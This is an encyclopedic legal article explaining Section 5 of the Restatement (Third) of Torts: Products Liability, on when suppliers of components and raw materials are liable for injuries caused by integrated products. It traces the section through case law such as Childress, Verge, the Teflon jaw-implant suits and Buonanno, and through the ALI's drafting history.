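# Section 5 of the Products Liability Restatement: When the Supplier of a Component Is Liable for the Finished Product

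## Component suppliers in American tort law before 1998

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability is an American legal rule on when a seller of parts or raw materials must pay for injuries or property damage caused by a finished product that someone else built. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the rule in 1998, after courts had spent decades on the question. In a typical case, a manufacturer sells a valve that works as it should. Another company builds the valve into a machine that lacks a proper safety control, the machine injures a worker, and the worker sues the valve's manufacturer.

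Lawyers use the word "component" for parts such as valves. It also covers raw materials, bulk goods and unfinished products such as a truck chassis, as long as the buyer builds them into another product, called the "integrated product".

The company that built the machine is the obvious defendant because it is legally responsible for everything it sells, including the components. Mansfield (1995), in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, listed the circumstances in which the supplier is sued. The builder may be insolvent, or the plaintiff may have missed the deadline for suing it. The builder may be the plaintiff's employer, and workers' compensation law generally bars employees from suing their employers over accidents at work. The builder may also be facing a claim itself and want the supplier to bear some of the cost.

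### Section 402A and comment p

A Restatement is the American Law Institute's (ALI's) attempt to set out judge-made law as a series of rules. Each rule, called the "black letter", is followed by comments and illustrations that explain it. A Restatement does not bind a court until that court adopts it. Courts adopt one section at a time, often along with its comments. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), for instance, the Tennessee Supreme Court traced its approval of Section 402A to a series of cases that began in 1966.

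The ALI endorsed Section 402A of the Second Restatement in 1965. The section imposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. A business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user must pay for the physical harm that follows, even if it took all possible care and never dealt with the victim. The product must also reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold", a condition that matters a great deal for components. The vast majority of states have adopted the section, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. Plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, and in the component cases they often brought both claims.

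A product can be defective in three ways, which the ALI defined in the 1998 Restatement:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own intended design, however careful the maker was.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect follows the same logic, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

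Some component cases were easy under any version of these rules. A supplier that shipped a wheel of brittle steel or a rotted plank was liable for the resulting accident. A supplier that had in effect designed the finished product, such as a company that furnished every part of a cattle feeder, could also be liable. The hard cases involved a well-made component in a machine that someone else had designed.

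For those cases lawyers looked to comment p to section 402A, headed "Further processing or substantial change". Under comment p, liability depends on whether responsibility for discovering and preventing the danger has shifted to the company that makes the changes. In the ALI's first example, a seller of pig iron, which has many possible uses, is less likely to face strict liability if the iron proves unsuitable for a child's tricycle that a remote buyer makes from it. In the second, a seller of raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic remains exposed to strict liability even though another company processes the beans.

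Both answers seem right, but "substantial change" explains neither. The iron and the beans both reach the consumer in altered form, yet only the seller of the iron is likely to escape liability. Valves and switches raise the opposite difficulty, because they sit in the assembled machine exactly as they left the factory. Mansfield pointed out that courts still relied on comment p to clear suppliers, without finding any physical or chemical change. The wording directed attention to what had happened to the material, when the parties were arguing about who should have dealt with the danger.

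### Suppliers who knew about the machine

Courts found a more useful formula in the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Jordan v. Whiting Corp.* (1973). John Jordan was electrocuted while working on an overhead crane at his employer's premises in Detroit. Nobody saw the accident. Whiting had made the crane's parts, and Dearborn Fabricating had assembled, sold and installed the crane. Most of the complaints against Whiting concerned things it had not done or controlled, such as the grounding and the lockout box. Whiting did make covers for the exposed electrical bars, but it said Jordan's employer had not wanted to buy them.

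The judges ruled for Whiting, holding that the duty to avoid foreseeable injury did not, "at least yet", require a supplier to anticipate that components "not in and of themselves dangerous or defective" might become dangerous because of the way another company integrated them. On appeal, the Michigan Supreme Court left that ruling in place in *Jordan v. Whiting Corp* (1976). It changed the result only for Dearborn, ruling in its favor as well because no evidence tied the grounding to the death.

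That was a fairly easy case for the supplier, since nothing in the record showed that Whiting knew how the buyer would assemble the parts. In *Childress v. Gresen Manufacturing Co.* (1989), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same sentence to a supplier that knew much more.

Ronald Childress split logs for a firewood seller. The machine he used, built by LaFont Log Splitting Company, pushed each log against a fixed wedge with a hydraulic ram. It had no "deadman's control", which halts the ram when the operator releases the lever. In February 1984 Childress let go of the lever to steady a log. The ram caught his thumb, he fell across the beam where he could not reach the lever, and the ram forced his legs against the wedge. Surgeons eventually had to amputate both legs.

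Gresen had made the ram's control valve to LaFont's order. It took a spring valve and added a part called a knock-out positioner, which kept the ram moving after the operator let go. It also modified the positioner so that the ram would retract by itself at the end of each stroke. According to the plaintiffs' expert, the spring valve without the positioner would have worked like a deadman's control. The plaintiffs also had evidence that LaFont's employees lacked the expertise to write technical specifications for a valve.

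The plaintiffs lost on summary judgment, without a trial. The court assumed that Gresen knew what the valve would do in the log splitter, but it saw a marked difference between knowing what equipment a part will go into and anticipating how that equipment might operate hazardously. Nobody alleged that the valve was dangerous before LaFont used it, and builders of fork lifts and garbage trucks commonly used the same type of valve. LaFont had not asked Gresen for any safety analysis. The court agreed with the trial judge that a duty to provide one would encourage suppliers to stay ignorant of their customers' plans or force them to hire an expert in each customer's business.

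The Sixth Circuit also distinguished *Scott v. Allen Bradley*, a 1984 Michigan decision against the maker of a power press switch. The switch lacked a guard that cost about a dollar, so the court placed the defect in the component itself, whereas LaFont had merely misapplied a sound valve. The distinction is a fine one, because the valve's supplier had added a part that defeated an automatic stop. The court answered that the stop had never been a safety feature and that a valve with a knock-out positioner was a recognized component in its own right.

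The supplier in the Eighth Circuit's *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment Company, Inc.* (1993) was in a more awkward position. Sandra Crossfield worked at a Missouri packing plant, at the discharge end of a machine that cleans hog intestines, or chitterlings. In June 1988 she reached up to free material from the moving chain. Her glove caught, and she lost three fingers. Surgeons reattached them but could not restore any feeling or function.

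Quality Control Equipment had sold that chain to the plant as a replacement part. It had bought the patent rights to the machine in 1983 and built machines of the same kind itself. In 1985 and 1986 it redesigned them, adding guards and automatic shut-off switches, because it worried that the chain might entangle somebody at the discharge end. It knew from the plant's orders that the plant still ran the old style of machine, and knew that the original design had no guards. It had never seen Crossfield's machine, and it sent no warning with the chain.

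A jury awarded Crossfield $1.25 million for failure to warn. The Eighth Circuit reversed, holding that Quality had no duty to warn. Crossfield's own expert had conceded that the chain was not unreasonably dangerous as shipped, and the hood and warning decal he recommended both belonged on the machine. The court reasoned that holding the seller of the chain liable would require suppliers to hire machine design experts to study systems they had no role in developing.

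That reason fits the facts badly. Quality had already discovered the hazard and dealt with it on its own machines, so it did not need to hire anyone to find it. The judges also quoted *Childress* for the point that a duty would assume that the supplier knew more than the maker of the finished product, but here the supplier may well have known more. Under the two decisions, a supplier was not liable merely because it could foresee the danger, but the reason for this remained rather unclear.

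### Who should have fitted the alarm?

The Third Circuit took a more direct approach in an older case, *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978). It assumed the finished product was defective and asked which company should have prevented the defect. Jesus Garcia Verge collected garbage on St. Croix in the Virgin Islands. In 1973 the driver of his truck reversed without warning and pinned him against a full garbage can, breaking his leg. Ford had built the cab and chassis, a general-purpose model called the F-700. Leach, a specialist company, had cut several feet off the chassis and mounted a garbage compactor on it. Neither company had installed a reversing alarm. Leach settled before trial, and a jury awarded Verge $75,000 against Ford.

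Ford argued that it was the wrong defendant, and the appeals court agreed. It dismissed the "substantial change" wording of section 402A in a footnote, as "of little assistance" in deciding who should have fitted the alarm. It looked instead to three factors:

| Factor | Question | Evidence in *Verge* |
|---|---|---|
| Trade custom | At what stage do companies generally install the device? | Inconclusive: Leach's president described only his own company's practice |
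| Relative expertise | Which company knows the design problem best? | Leach, which had been in the garbage truck business since 1932 |
| Practicality | At what stage is installation most feasible? | Leach's, because many other uses of the F-700 needed no alarm |

The court relied heavily on practicality. The same chassis would have been safe without an alarm if it had a flat bed and a clear rear view, and no evidence showed that Ford could tell which trucks would be used to collect garbage. The court contrasted *Bexiga v. Havir*, a New Jersey case about a punch press without a safety device. There a jury could have found that one device would work for every use of the press, so the manufacturer could not simply leave it to customers to provide one.

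Like the courts in *Childress* and *Crossfield*, the Third Circuit did not base its decision on the supplier's ignorance. It expressly declined to suggest that Ford could not foresee the conversion to a garbage truck. But the three factors made outcomes hard to predict, because each depends on evidence about a particular trade. In 1993 another federal appeals court, using the same factors, revived a claim against a diesel engine maker because the record contained too little evidence on all three.

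### The jaw-implant suits

Suppliers won their largest run of cases in litigation over a failed jaw implant. Between 1983 and 1988, Vitek sold thousands of implants for the temporomandibular joint, which connects the jaw to the skull. It made them partly from Teflon, which it bought from DuPont. Early clinical experience was good, but later reports indicated that the implants broke into fragments and injured patients. Vitek petitioned for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, arguing that it knew or should have known that Teflon was unsuitable for the implants.

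DuPont had only sold the raw material, and Mansfield reported that by late 1995 it had won every appeal. He listed appeals from six federal circuits and the appellate courts of four states. The remaining federal suits, from about twenty-eight states, went to a single court in Minnesota, which granted DuPont summary judgment in all of them. The court called the principle the "raw material supplier defense" and acknowledged that it also covered some components. The same year, the court in charge of the federal breast-implant litigation relied on several of these rulings to clear Scotfoam, a supplier of polyurethane foam, under the law of all thirty-nine jurisdictions involved. It cleared Scotfoam despite allegations that the company knew of the hazards.

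Fischer (2002), in *Product Liability*, a law professor's commentary on the component cases, judged the Teflon results "eminently sensible". DuPont had developed Teflon for industry and sold very little of it to device makers. Research into its medical safety would most likely have cost far more than those sales brought in, so a duty to do the research would have given DuPont a strong reason to stop selling Teflon for any medical purpose, including good ones. Device makers can do the research and recover the cost in the price of the device. Mansfield cited press reports from 1994 and 1995 that suppliers were already leaving the implant market, which he attributed to the expense of defending lawsuits that they were winning.

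In a 1994 article, another law professor, Mark Hager, complained that the rulings did little to deter "future DuPonts". He wanted courts to weigh how much the supplier knew, how many companies stood between it and the user, and how much the material had changed along the way. Mansfield replied that such a balancing test would give judges and juries little practical guidance.

### Mansfield's multi-use rule

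Mansfield had represented DuPont in the jaw-implant suits since 1992, as he disclosed on the first page of his article. He defended the results but rejected the usual explanations for them. It is circular to say that suppliers won because their components were "nondefective", since a missing warning can itself be a defect. Fitness for ordinary purposes does not explain the results either. The chemical that gives propane its smell does its ordinary job well, yet courts have allowed claims that its supplier failed to warn that the smell can fade. Lack of knowledge cannot explain *Childress* or *Crossfield*.

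In Mansfield's own account, a supplier was liable for design or warnings only where the danger came with most or all uses of the component. Raw asbestos and lead, for example, are hazardous whatever the buyer makes of them. A part with a single use can also qualify, as a swimming pool liner did in *Fleck v. KDI Sylvan Pools* (1992). If a well-made component has many safe uses and becomes dangerous only in one company's product, that company alone is responsible, even if the supplier could have foreseen the danger. Mansfield distinguished this principle from the sophisticated purchaser rule, under which a bulk supplier may rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn users.

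Mismatched tires and rims can explode on any vehicle, and courts usually held that their suppliers could be liable for not warning of this danger. Suppliers of multi-purpose chassis, however, generally won when the risk arose from one specialized conversion, as Ford did in *Verge*. In *Liability of Suppliers of Natural Raw Materials*, Madden (1997) found that courts also did not impose liability for natural materials sold in bulk, although he thought the growing number of separately named defenses had caused confusion.

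The rule was still Mansfield's reconstruction, and he admitted that few courts had expressly adopted it. He set aside as exceptional a 1975 case in which a chemical supplier allegedly had reason to know that its customer was selling illegal fireworks kits. Fischer agreed that most suppliers win but doubted that any bright-line rule could resolve such varied cases. One of his examples is a 1993 decision that the maker of a multi-purpose electrical switch could be liable for not warning a buyer that metallic dust from the buyer's machine might make the button stick. *Crossfield* also fits the rule poorly. Mansfield counted the chain among the multi-use components, but its manufacturer had made it specifically to fit that model of chitterling machine. The Eighth Circuit treated this as a further reason to rule for the supplier, whereas under Mansfield's rule a danger in the chain's only use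 would have counted against the supplier.

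## What section 5 says and how its two grounds of liability work

Section 5 applies to businesses that sell or distribute components, including distributors that never made the part. The rule deals with harm that the integrated product causes to people or property, and the supplier is liable on either of two grounds:

- Ground (a): the component is "defective in itself", and that defect causes the harm.
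- Ground (b): the supplier "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

The plaintiff must prove all three requirements of ground (b). A supplier that helped design a machine is not liable under this ground if the machine is not defective, or if something other than a defect in it caused the injury.

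Both grounds are conditions for liability. *Component Suppliers* (Bowbeer, 2000), a talk by a senior lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, stressed that section 5 is therefore "not a defense". The plaintiff has to prove a defective component or substantial participation, and the supplier does not have to disprove them. This reading favors suppliers, but it fits the section's wording. Many courts and lawyers still call the rule a defense. In *Webb v. Special Electric Company, Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court of California listed it among the defenses to a claim about missing warnings, and *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article, advises lawyers on raising it as one. The label could decide a case where nobody can find out who designed what, because the side with the burden of proof would lose.

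### A component that is defective in itself

To decide whether a component is "defective in itself", a court applies the Restatement's general rules on defects in manufacture, design and warnings, since section 5 has no separate test. The court judges the component as it was when the supplier sold it. The rule on manufacturing defects can be applied with little trouble, but the rules on design and warnings are harder to apply because the danger of a part often depends on what the buyer puts around it. Comment b gives two illustrations.

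The pool-liner illustration comes from *Fleck v. KDI Sylvan Pools*. A man was paralyzed when he dived into an above-ground pool without knowing how deep it was. The replacement liner had no depth markings. Its manufacturer argued that it had supplied only a component, and that the danger arose only after somebody installed the liner and filled the pool. The Third Circuit upheld the jury's verdict against the manufacturer because the liner had "but one purpose". In the Restatement's version, the manufacturer is liable if a liner without markings is "defectively designed for all swimming pool installations".

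In the other illustration, a company sells foam in bulk for many uses, and a buyer makes disposable dishware from it. Both know that this use may be dangerous. The foam supplier is not liable for failing to warn about the danger.

Real disputes over foam can be harder to classify. In February 2003, stage fireworks set fire to polyurethane foam on the walls and ceiling of The Station, a Rhode Island nightclub, and 100 people died. According to the plaintiffs, a local distributor had bought the foam in bulk, cut it into an egg-crate pattern and sold it to the club's landlords, who put it up as soundproofing. The foam manufacturers relied on section 5. In *Gray v. Derderian* (2005), a federal district judge in Rhode Island refused to dismiss the claims, at a stage when he had to assume the allegations were true. The plaintiffs alleged that the foam ignited too easily, burned too vigorously and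 gave off toxic smoke. Those complaints apply to the foam wherever there is a risk of fire, so the case is closer to the pool liner than to the dishware.

A component can also pose the same danger in all of its many uses. In *Beauchamp v. Russell* (1982), a federal court in Georgia considered an air valve that manufacturers put into many kinds of machines. A worker was trying to clear a jam in a box-stacking machine. The power was off, but air pressure remained in the lines, and the machine closed its plates on him. He argued that the valve's manufacturer should have warned the machine's builder that the valve could set off a machine with no power, and should have explained how to install the valve so that the plates would return to a neutral position. He had evidence that one set of warnings and instructions would work for every buyer. The court left the question to a jury, reasoning that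 the duty to collect and pass on information should rest with whoever could do so at the lowest cost.

*Beauchamp* is older than section 5, but Fischer thought the case could have the same result under the new rule. The valve's manufacturer had no part in designing the box stacker, so ground (b) would not apply, but the missing instructions could still make the valve defective in itself.

That possibility brings back Mansfield's complaint that "nondefective" is a circular explanation of why suppliers win. He cited *Koonce v. Quaker Safety Products* (1986), in which a munitions worker died after his safety suit failed to protect him in a flash fire. The suit's manufacturer argued it had merely supplied a nondefective component of a safety system. The Fifth Circuit replied that the lack of a warning could itself be the defect. Design claims have the same problem, because a part that works well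 in most machines may still be badly designed for a foreseeable use in another.

The objection applies to ground (a) as well. Under the general test for a warning defect alone, the log-splitter valve in *Childress* might well count as defective, yet its supplier won. The black letter leaves open when a missing warning makes a component defective, and the comments mostly answer that question by ruling out a duty to warn in particular situations.

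Fischer expected most disputes to be about ground (a), because suppliers rarely take a substantial part in designing their customers' products. Most of the analysis would therefore depend on the general rules on defects. He found that those rules give little guidance about components, and that the comments to section 5 are helpful but incomplete.

### Raw materials and unfinished products

Under comment c, a supplier of raw materials is not liable for the defective design of the integrated product, because that product's manufacturer has "a significant comparative advantage" in choosing materials. The comment applies the same reasoning to warnings. A supplier with a duty to warn would have to become an expert in "a multitude of different end-products" and investigate how manufacturers outside its control used its material.

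This reasoning concerns dangers that come from the buyer's choices. It is less convincing when the material itself is dangerous, and courts have disagreed about asbestos. In the Delaware Superior Court's *In re Asbestos Litigation* (2017), Raymond Leathers had hung sheetrock and sanded joint compound in new houses. Union Carbide had supplied asbestos fiber to a manufacturer of the compound. The judge, applying Rhode Island law, reasoned that a raw, unadulterated material cannot be defectively designed or manufactured, and concluded that Union Carbide had no duty to warn. This is the circularity that Mansfield described, because a missing warning is a third kind of defect, which can exist even when the other two do not.

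The California Supreme Court held in *Webb* that a company supplying a hazardous raw material for any purpose has a duty to warn about the material's dangers. This rule fits the pool-liner illustration better, because asbestos dust is dangerous whatever the buyer makes from the fiber.

Comment c also assumes that there is an end product. In the Supreme Court of California's *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), a foundry worker with a lung disease sued companies that had supplied the foundry, alleging that their materials gave off harmful fumes and dust when used as intended. The court let the suit proceed because the component parts doctrine did not protect the suppliers when their materials had allegedly injured him directly, not as part of a finished product.

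Comment d covers unfinished products. Its example is a truck chassis, which a buyer might turn into a cement mixer, a garbage truck or a flatbed. The seller is ordinarily not liable for leaving out a safety feature "peculiar to the specific adaptation", because the same feature may be unnecessary or unsuitable on another truck. For the same reasons, the comment also opposes a duty to warn buyers or users about dangers that come from such adaptations. The court in *Verge* reached the same result for Ford's chassis, but only after weighing its three factors.

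*Pantazis v. Mack Trucks, Inc.*, a 2017 Massachusetts Appeals Court decision, shows how far this protection can go. In 1987 Mark Fidrych bought a Mack truck with a cab, chassis and engine but no body. He had it converted into a dump truck, and nobody now knows who did the work. The tilting mechanism drew power from the transmission through a "power take-off", a device whose short spinning post can drive many kinds of equipment. Dana Corporation made the device. In Fidrych's truck the post turned an exposed shaft and joint. In April 2009 he was working on the truck at his farm, and later that day somebody found him dead underneath it with his clothing caught in the joint. Whoever built the mechanism could have added guards, or avoided the exposed shaft by attaching the hydraulic pump directly to the power take-off.

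On appeal, his widow, Ann Pantazis, argued that Mack and Dana could foresee exposed shafts and so should have given better warnings about them, but she did not claim that the truck or the power take-off was badly designed. Mack had designed the transmission to accept a power take-off, and both companies had issued warnings about exposed shafts. Mack's appeared about halfway through a 112-page manual.

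The Massachusetts Appeals Court ruled for both companies. It treated whether they had a duty as a question of law and public policy, regardless of what they could foresee, and held that they had not taken on a duty by choosing to warn. It also rejected the argument that users would otherwise go unwarned, because the unknown builder might well have owed them a warning. The court relied mainly on a 1986 Massachusetts decision about scaffolding motors and cited comment d as further support, so Mack and Dana would probably have won without section 5.

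### When the supplier knows more than the buyer

Under comment b, a supplier need not warn a "sophisticated buyer", or the finished product's users, that a component is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose. The comment leaves open whether a supplier must warn an unsophisticated buyer when the supplier knows the risk and knows that the buyer does not.

Bowbeer read comment b as allowing for a duty to warn in "special circumstances", which would generally involve "a tremendous imbalance" between what the supplier and the buyer know. *The Buck Stops Here* goes further, stating that a supplier with inherently superior knowledge, or with a clearly ignorant buyer, cannot avoid liability. Whether such a supplier is always liable is an open question.

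The older cases do not settle the question either. DuPont won the jaw-implant suits even on the assumption that it knew of the risks, but Bowbeer noted the condition that DuPont also knew, or had reason to know, that the implant manufacturer was aware of them. The outcomes in *Childress* and *Crossfield* did not depend on whether the supplier knew that its buyer was unaware of the risks.

There is a good economic argument for imposing a duty on a supplier that already knows of the danger. It would not have to hire experts to study other companies' machines, so the usual objection about that expense does not apply. Fischer made this point about manufacturers that build a component to a customer's design while knowing that the design is excessively dangerous, since detecting the danger costs them nothing. The counterargument, from *Childress*, is that a duty would encourage suppliers to stay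 ignorant.

Section 5 works differently from the sophisticated purchaser rule, though the two are easy to confuse because comment b uses the term "sophisticated buyer" and comment a lists the rule among the names courts have used for the protection of component suppliers. Under section 5, the supplier of a sound component generally has no duty to warn about dangers that the buyer creates by integrating it. The sophisticated purchaser rule applies to a supplier that does have a duty to warn about its own product, and that may be able to fulfil it by relying on the buyer. The 1998 Restatement covers that kind of reliance in comment i to section 2, as part of its general rules on warnings.

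*Webb* shows why the difference matters. Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, whose pipe contained traces of it. William Webb handled the pipe as a warehouseman and truck driver, and in 2011 doctors diagnosed him with a fatal cancer. Johns-Manville had known about the hazards of asbestos since the 1930s, and the plaintiffs' own expert could not name an American company that knew more about them.

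Special Electric still lost. The Supreme Court of California held that a supplier must either adequately warn the buyer or sell to a sufficiently knowledgeable buyer, and in both cases must reasonably rely on the buyer to warn others. Whether that reliance was reasonable is usually a question for the jury, and the trial judge was wrong to override this jury's verdict, which assigned Special Electric 18 percent of the fault.

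Fischer thought the sophisticated purchaser rule was a poor guide to component cases because it presupposes that a supplier must always warn the assembler about risks the supplier knows of or could discover. In his view, the Teflon rulings show that foreseeing a risk is not enough to create that duty.

### Taking part in the design

Comment e explains what counts as substantial participation under ground (b). At the buyer's request, the supplier may design a component specifically for the integrated product or help modify the product to accept the component. The supplier may also play "a substantial role in deciding which component best serves" the product. Merely designing a component to the buyer's specifications, or providing technical service or advice about it, is not enough.

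Bowbeer explained the distinction by comparing two customers. One asks for a part that will last a given number of cycles at a given temperature, and the supplier provides it. The other describes the finished product and asks for help developing or choosing the right part. Only the second request can lead to liability under ground (b).

Two cases fall on the safe side of that line. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), which *The Buck Stops Here* describes, a sheet-metal company built a tank to specifications that called for holes for safety devices. The tank went into a larger system without the devices, and the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for the company. In a 1997 breast-implant ruling that Bowbeer cited, the court held that General Electric's technical and processing advice to implant manufacturers about its silicone gel was not substantial participation.

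*Childress* would be a closer case under comment e. A plaintiff could describe the modified valve as a component designed for a particular product. The supplier could answer that it merely added a feature its customer ordered.

The leading case on both grounds is *Buonanno v. Colmar Belting Co., Inc.*, which the Supreme Court of Rhode Island decided in 1999. Americo Buonanno was a supervisor at a recycling plant. In September 1993 he switched off a conveyor belt that was running off track and climbed onto a catwalk to look for the cause. Somebody restarted the belt. Buonanno lost his balance, and his arm went into the "nip point", where the belt meets a pulley. Surgeons amputated the arm at the elbow. The nip point had no guard. An inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had warned the plant about the missing guard about three weeks earlier.

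A welder had built the conveyor. He would tell Colmar, a parts distributor, the belt's length and speed, and Colmar would work out which parts he needed. Colmar also chose the manufacturers. Emerson Power Transmission had made the pulley and shipped it directly to the plant.

All five judges sent the claim against Colmar back for trial. They rejected its argument that a mere distributor was immune, and held that a jury could find that Colmar's selection of the parts was substantial participation. There were also signs that Colmar and the plant had developed a series of conveyors together. Beauvais (2000), in *1999 Survey of Rhode Island Law*, concluded from the ruling that component manufacturers and distributors cannot escape liability just by arguing that they have no duty.

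Emerson had played no part in designing the conveyor, so the claim against it depended on ground (a), on which the judges split three to two. The majority ruled for Emerson because the pulley was harmless until the buyer combined it with a belt and left the nip point unguarded. Justice Goldberg would have let a jury decide whether the pulley's design was defective, since Emerson made another version to order with steel welded around its edge. Justice Flanders agreed, and would also have treated the pulley as defective in itself if it lacked an adequate warning, because Emerson's lawyer had conceded that, as far as the company knew, every one of these pulleys ended up in a conveyor with a nip point.

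The pool-liner illustration supports Flanders. A liner is also harmless until somebody installs it and fills the pool, so the majority's reasoning would seem to clear the liner's manufacturer too. A better distinction is that depth markings belong on the liner, whereas the defendants said a welder normally custom-made the guard for each conveyor.

Fischer raised the same practical point about Colmar. He preferred "substantial participation" to the old "substantial change" test because a company that helps design a product bears some moral responsibility for it and has some control over its safety. But participation does not show who could have fitted the guard. Fischer argued that if only the welder could make one, Colmar should not be liable for the missing guard just because it had helped with the design. He thought *Verge*'s three factors would have handled this better. The opposite mistake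 is also possible. In *Beauchamp*, the valve's manufacturer had no role in the design but was in a good position to give instructions.

Bowbeer reads ground (b) to cover only participation that contributed to the defect, which would answer part of this criticism. The black-letter text requires only that the integration of the component make the product defective. Under her reading, a jury would have to consider what Colmar could have done about the nip point. Colmar could at least have recommended a guard and did not, but the plant had already ignored the same advice from OSHA.

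## How the rule was drafted and the reasons given for it

The words "substantially participates" came late in the drafting. According to Madden, in *Recent Federal and American Law Institute Products Liability Reform Initiatives*, the ALI's governing Council decided in May 1992 to begin a third Restatement of Torts. It started with products liability and appointed two law professors, James Henderson of Cornell and Aaron Twerski of Brooklyn Law School, as Reporters to write the drafts.

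Henderson and Twerski published their own proposal for revising section 402A the same year, with no rule for components. As Mansfield pointed out, they covered misuse, modification and alteration in a single paragraph and treated all three as questions of "proximate cause", meaning whether a defect is closely enough connected to an injury. That would leave most such disputes to juries. Mansfield found this ironic, because they generally wanted products law to be more predictable and judges to be firmer with weak claims.

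### From a comment to a section

In May 1994 the ALI's members approved the general direction of the first tentative draft without voting on its provisions, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*. In Tentative Draft No. 2, dated March 13, 1995, the Reporters put components and raw materials under the same rules as finished products and left out any equivalent of comment p.

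A supplier of sound material could still have won under that draft by persuading the court that the material was not defective. Mansfield worried that courts would apply the general rules on design and warnings to a valve as if it were a whole machine. He also called the draft's survey of the case law "selective and misleading". The survey omitted *Childress*, *Crossfield* and *Fleck*, along with nineteen published rulings in DuPont's favor. The only jaw-implant decision it included was an early ruling against DuPont that the same court later changed. Mansfield was DuPont's lawyer and had an interest in the outcome, but so many omissions are hard to defend in a text meant to restate existing law.

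ALI members adopted much of the draft in May 1995. Patterson (1996), in *The citadel reburied Restatement of the Law Third Torts*, reported that their approval was subject to "editorial improvements" and to a chance to revisit the text. That reservation later mattered for components. Mansfield reported dissatisfaction at the ALI that month with the treatment of raw material suppliers, and some scholars wanted to keep the ideas in comment p.

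The Reporters responded in Council Draft No. 3, dated November 15, 1995, by adding comment o to section 2, which defines the three kinds of defect. Under comment o, a component was not defectively designed if its seller lacked "substantial control over the design of the final, assembled product". Component sellers would not "ordinarily" have a duty to warn end users. Claims against raw material suppliers would succeed even more rarely, because manufacturers of finished products had a "large comparative advantage" in deciding on design and warnings. The Reporters also cited many of the missing cases.

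The comment became a separate section within a few months. Tentative Draft No. 3 contained a section 10 on components by May 1996, when the New Jersey Supreme Court decided *Zaza*, the case about the sheet-metal tank. Justice Garibaldi (1996) quoted the section's reasoning in the majority opinion and summarized the rule as covering a supplier that "substantially participated in the design of the final product". That draft had therefore probably replaced "control" with "participation", although the wording is her paraphrase. It is unclear why the Reporters changed the word.

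The change favors plaintiffs. Colmar, the distributor in *Buonanno*, chose the parts for a conveyor that a welder built. It could plausibly have denied substantial control over the conveyor's design, but it had more trouble denying that it took part in the design. The rule's structure also changed. Under comment o the issue was still whether the component was defective, but under ground (b) of section 5 a supplier can be liable for a defect in the whole product even if its component is sound.

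The members approved most of Tentative Draft No. 3 in May 1996. That November, Henderson sorted what he called a "jumble" of some twenty sections into chapters. According to his account in *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997), sections 5 to 8 became a group on special products and markets. Section 10 probably became section 5 then, and it has that number in the Proposed Final Draft of April 1997. The ALI approved that draft, with revisions, in May 1997 and published the final text on May 6, 1998.

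Mansfield got part of what he wanted. He had asked the ALI to keep comment p or something like it, and preferably to add an express limit protecting suppliers of multi-use components. The Reporters gave component suppliers their own section but did not include a multi-use test in the black letter. Mansfield had also objected to an illustration in the November 1995 draft under which the supplier of a multi-purpose material might be liable for not warning about one particular use. Under the final comment b, a supplier may still have a duty to give such a warning if the buyer is unsophisticated.

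In his article on natural raw materials, Madden asked for a comment stating that sellers of these materials are not liable unless the material itself has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk of physical injury. Comment c is close to this, but it covers raw materials in general.

### Why liability would be "unjust and inefficient"

The Reporters set out the main argument for section 5 in comment a. It has four steps:

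1. The component is sound, and the integrated product is defective because of how its manufacturer used the component.
2. A supplier that was liable for the integrated product would have to scrutinize it, despite having had no role in developing it.
3. The supplier would therefore need enough expertise to review the manufacturer's decisions.
4. The manufacturer is already responsible for those decisions.

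The Products Liability Restatement concluded that liability would be "unjust and inefficient". The 1996 draft had called it "unjust, impractical, and inefficient" and referred expressly to the "substantial costs" of the review.

Injustice and inefficiency are separate objections to holding the supplier liable. Liability is inefficient if the supplier's review of the finished product costs more than it saves. It could be unjust even if the review were free, because the supplier would be paying for somebody else's mistake.

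Fischer explained the fairness argument in terms of corrective justice, the idea that whoever wrongfully causes an injury should put it right. The manufacturer of a sound bolt is too remotely connected to a car's bad design to be morally responsible for the resulting accident, but a company that designs a product and supplies all its parts is plainly responsible for an accident caused by a bad design. Fischer also quoted a 1999 article in which Madden argued that raw material sellers have not "in any meaningful way" caused the plaintiff's harm.

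Mansfield offered another fairness argument, which starts from a theory that selling a product carries an implied promise that it is safe, and that warnings correct any false impression. A seller of a general-purpose valve arguably implies that it is safe to handle, but it is hard to see how the sale could also imply that the valve will work well in a log splitter. The argument is weaker when the buyer and seller have discussed the log splitter.

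Writers on the subject often mix arguments about fairness with arguments about cost. Madden, in a passage that Bowbeer quoted, called broad supplier liability "unjust" because it would turn suppliers into "hall monitors" for countless uses of their products, which is mostly an objection to the burden. Fischer treated fairness and efficiency separately and proposed that courts hold a supplier liable for a defect in the finished product only when both support liability.

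The cost argument in comment a also leaves out the possibility that a liable supplier could pay the claims and raise its prices, as it might for any other business risk, without reviewing anybody's designs. Whether that would work depends on how large the claims are compared with sales. In the jaw-implant litigation, Judge Bowman (1996) noted in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* that each implant sold for at least fifty dollars but contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon. DuPont could hardly have recovered the cost of about 280 lawsuits from sales on that scale. A company that sells a costly engine to a truck manufacturer is in a very different position, but comment a does not distinguish between the two.

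### Information costs

Mansfield's own defense of the suppliers starts from the idea that a manufacturer has two things to sell, the product and information about its dangers. If the market for information worked well, consumers would buy as much safety information as they wanted, and product liability law would be unnecessary. But that market works badly, partly because people can easily use information they have not paid for. The law therefore makes manufacturers supply the product and the information together, so anyone who sells a ladder, for example, must also supply the warnings.

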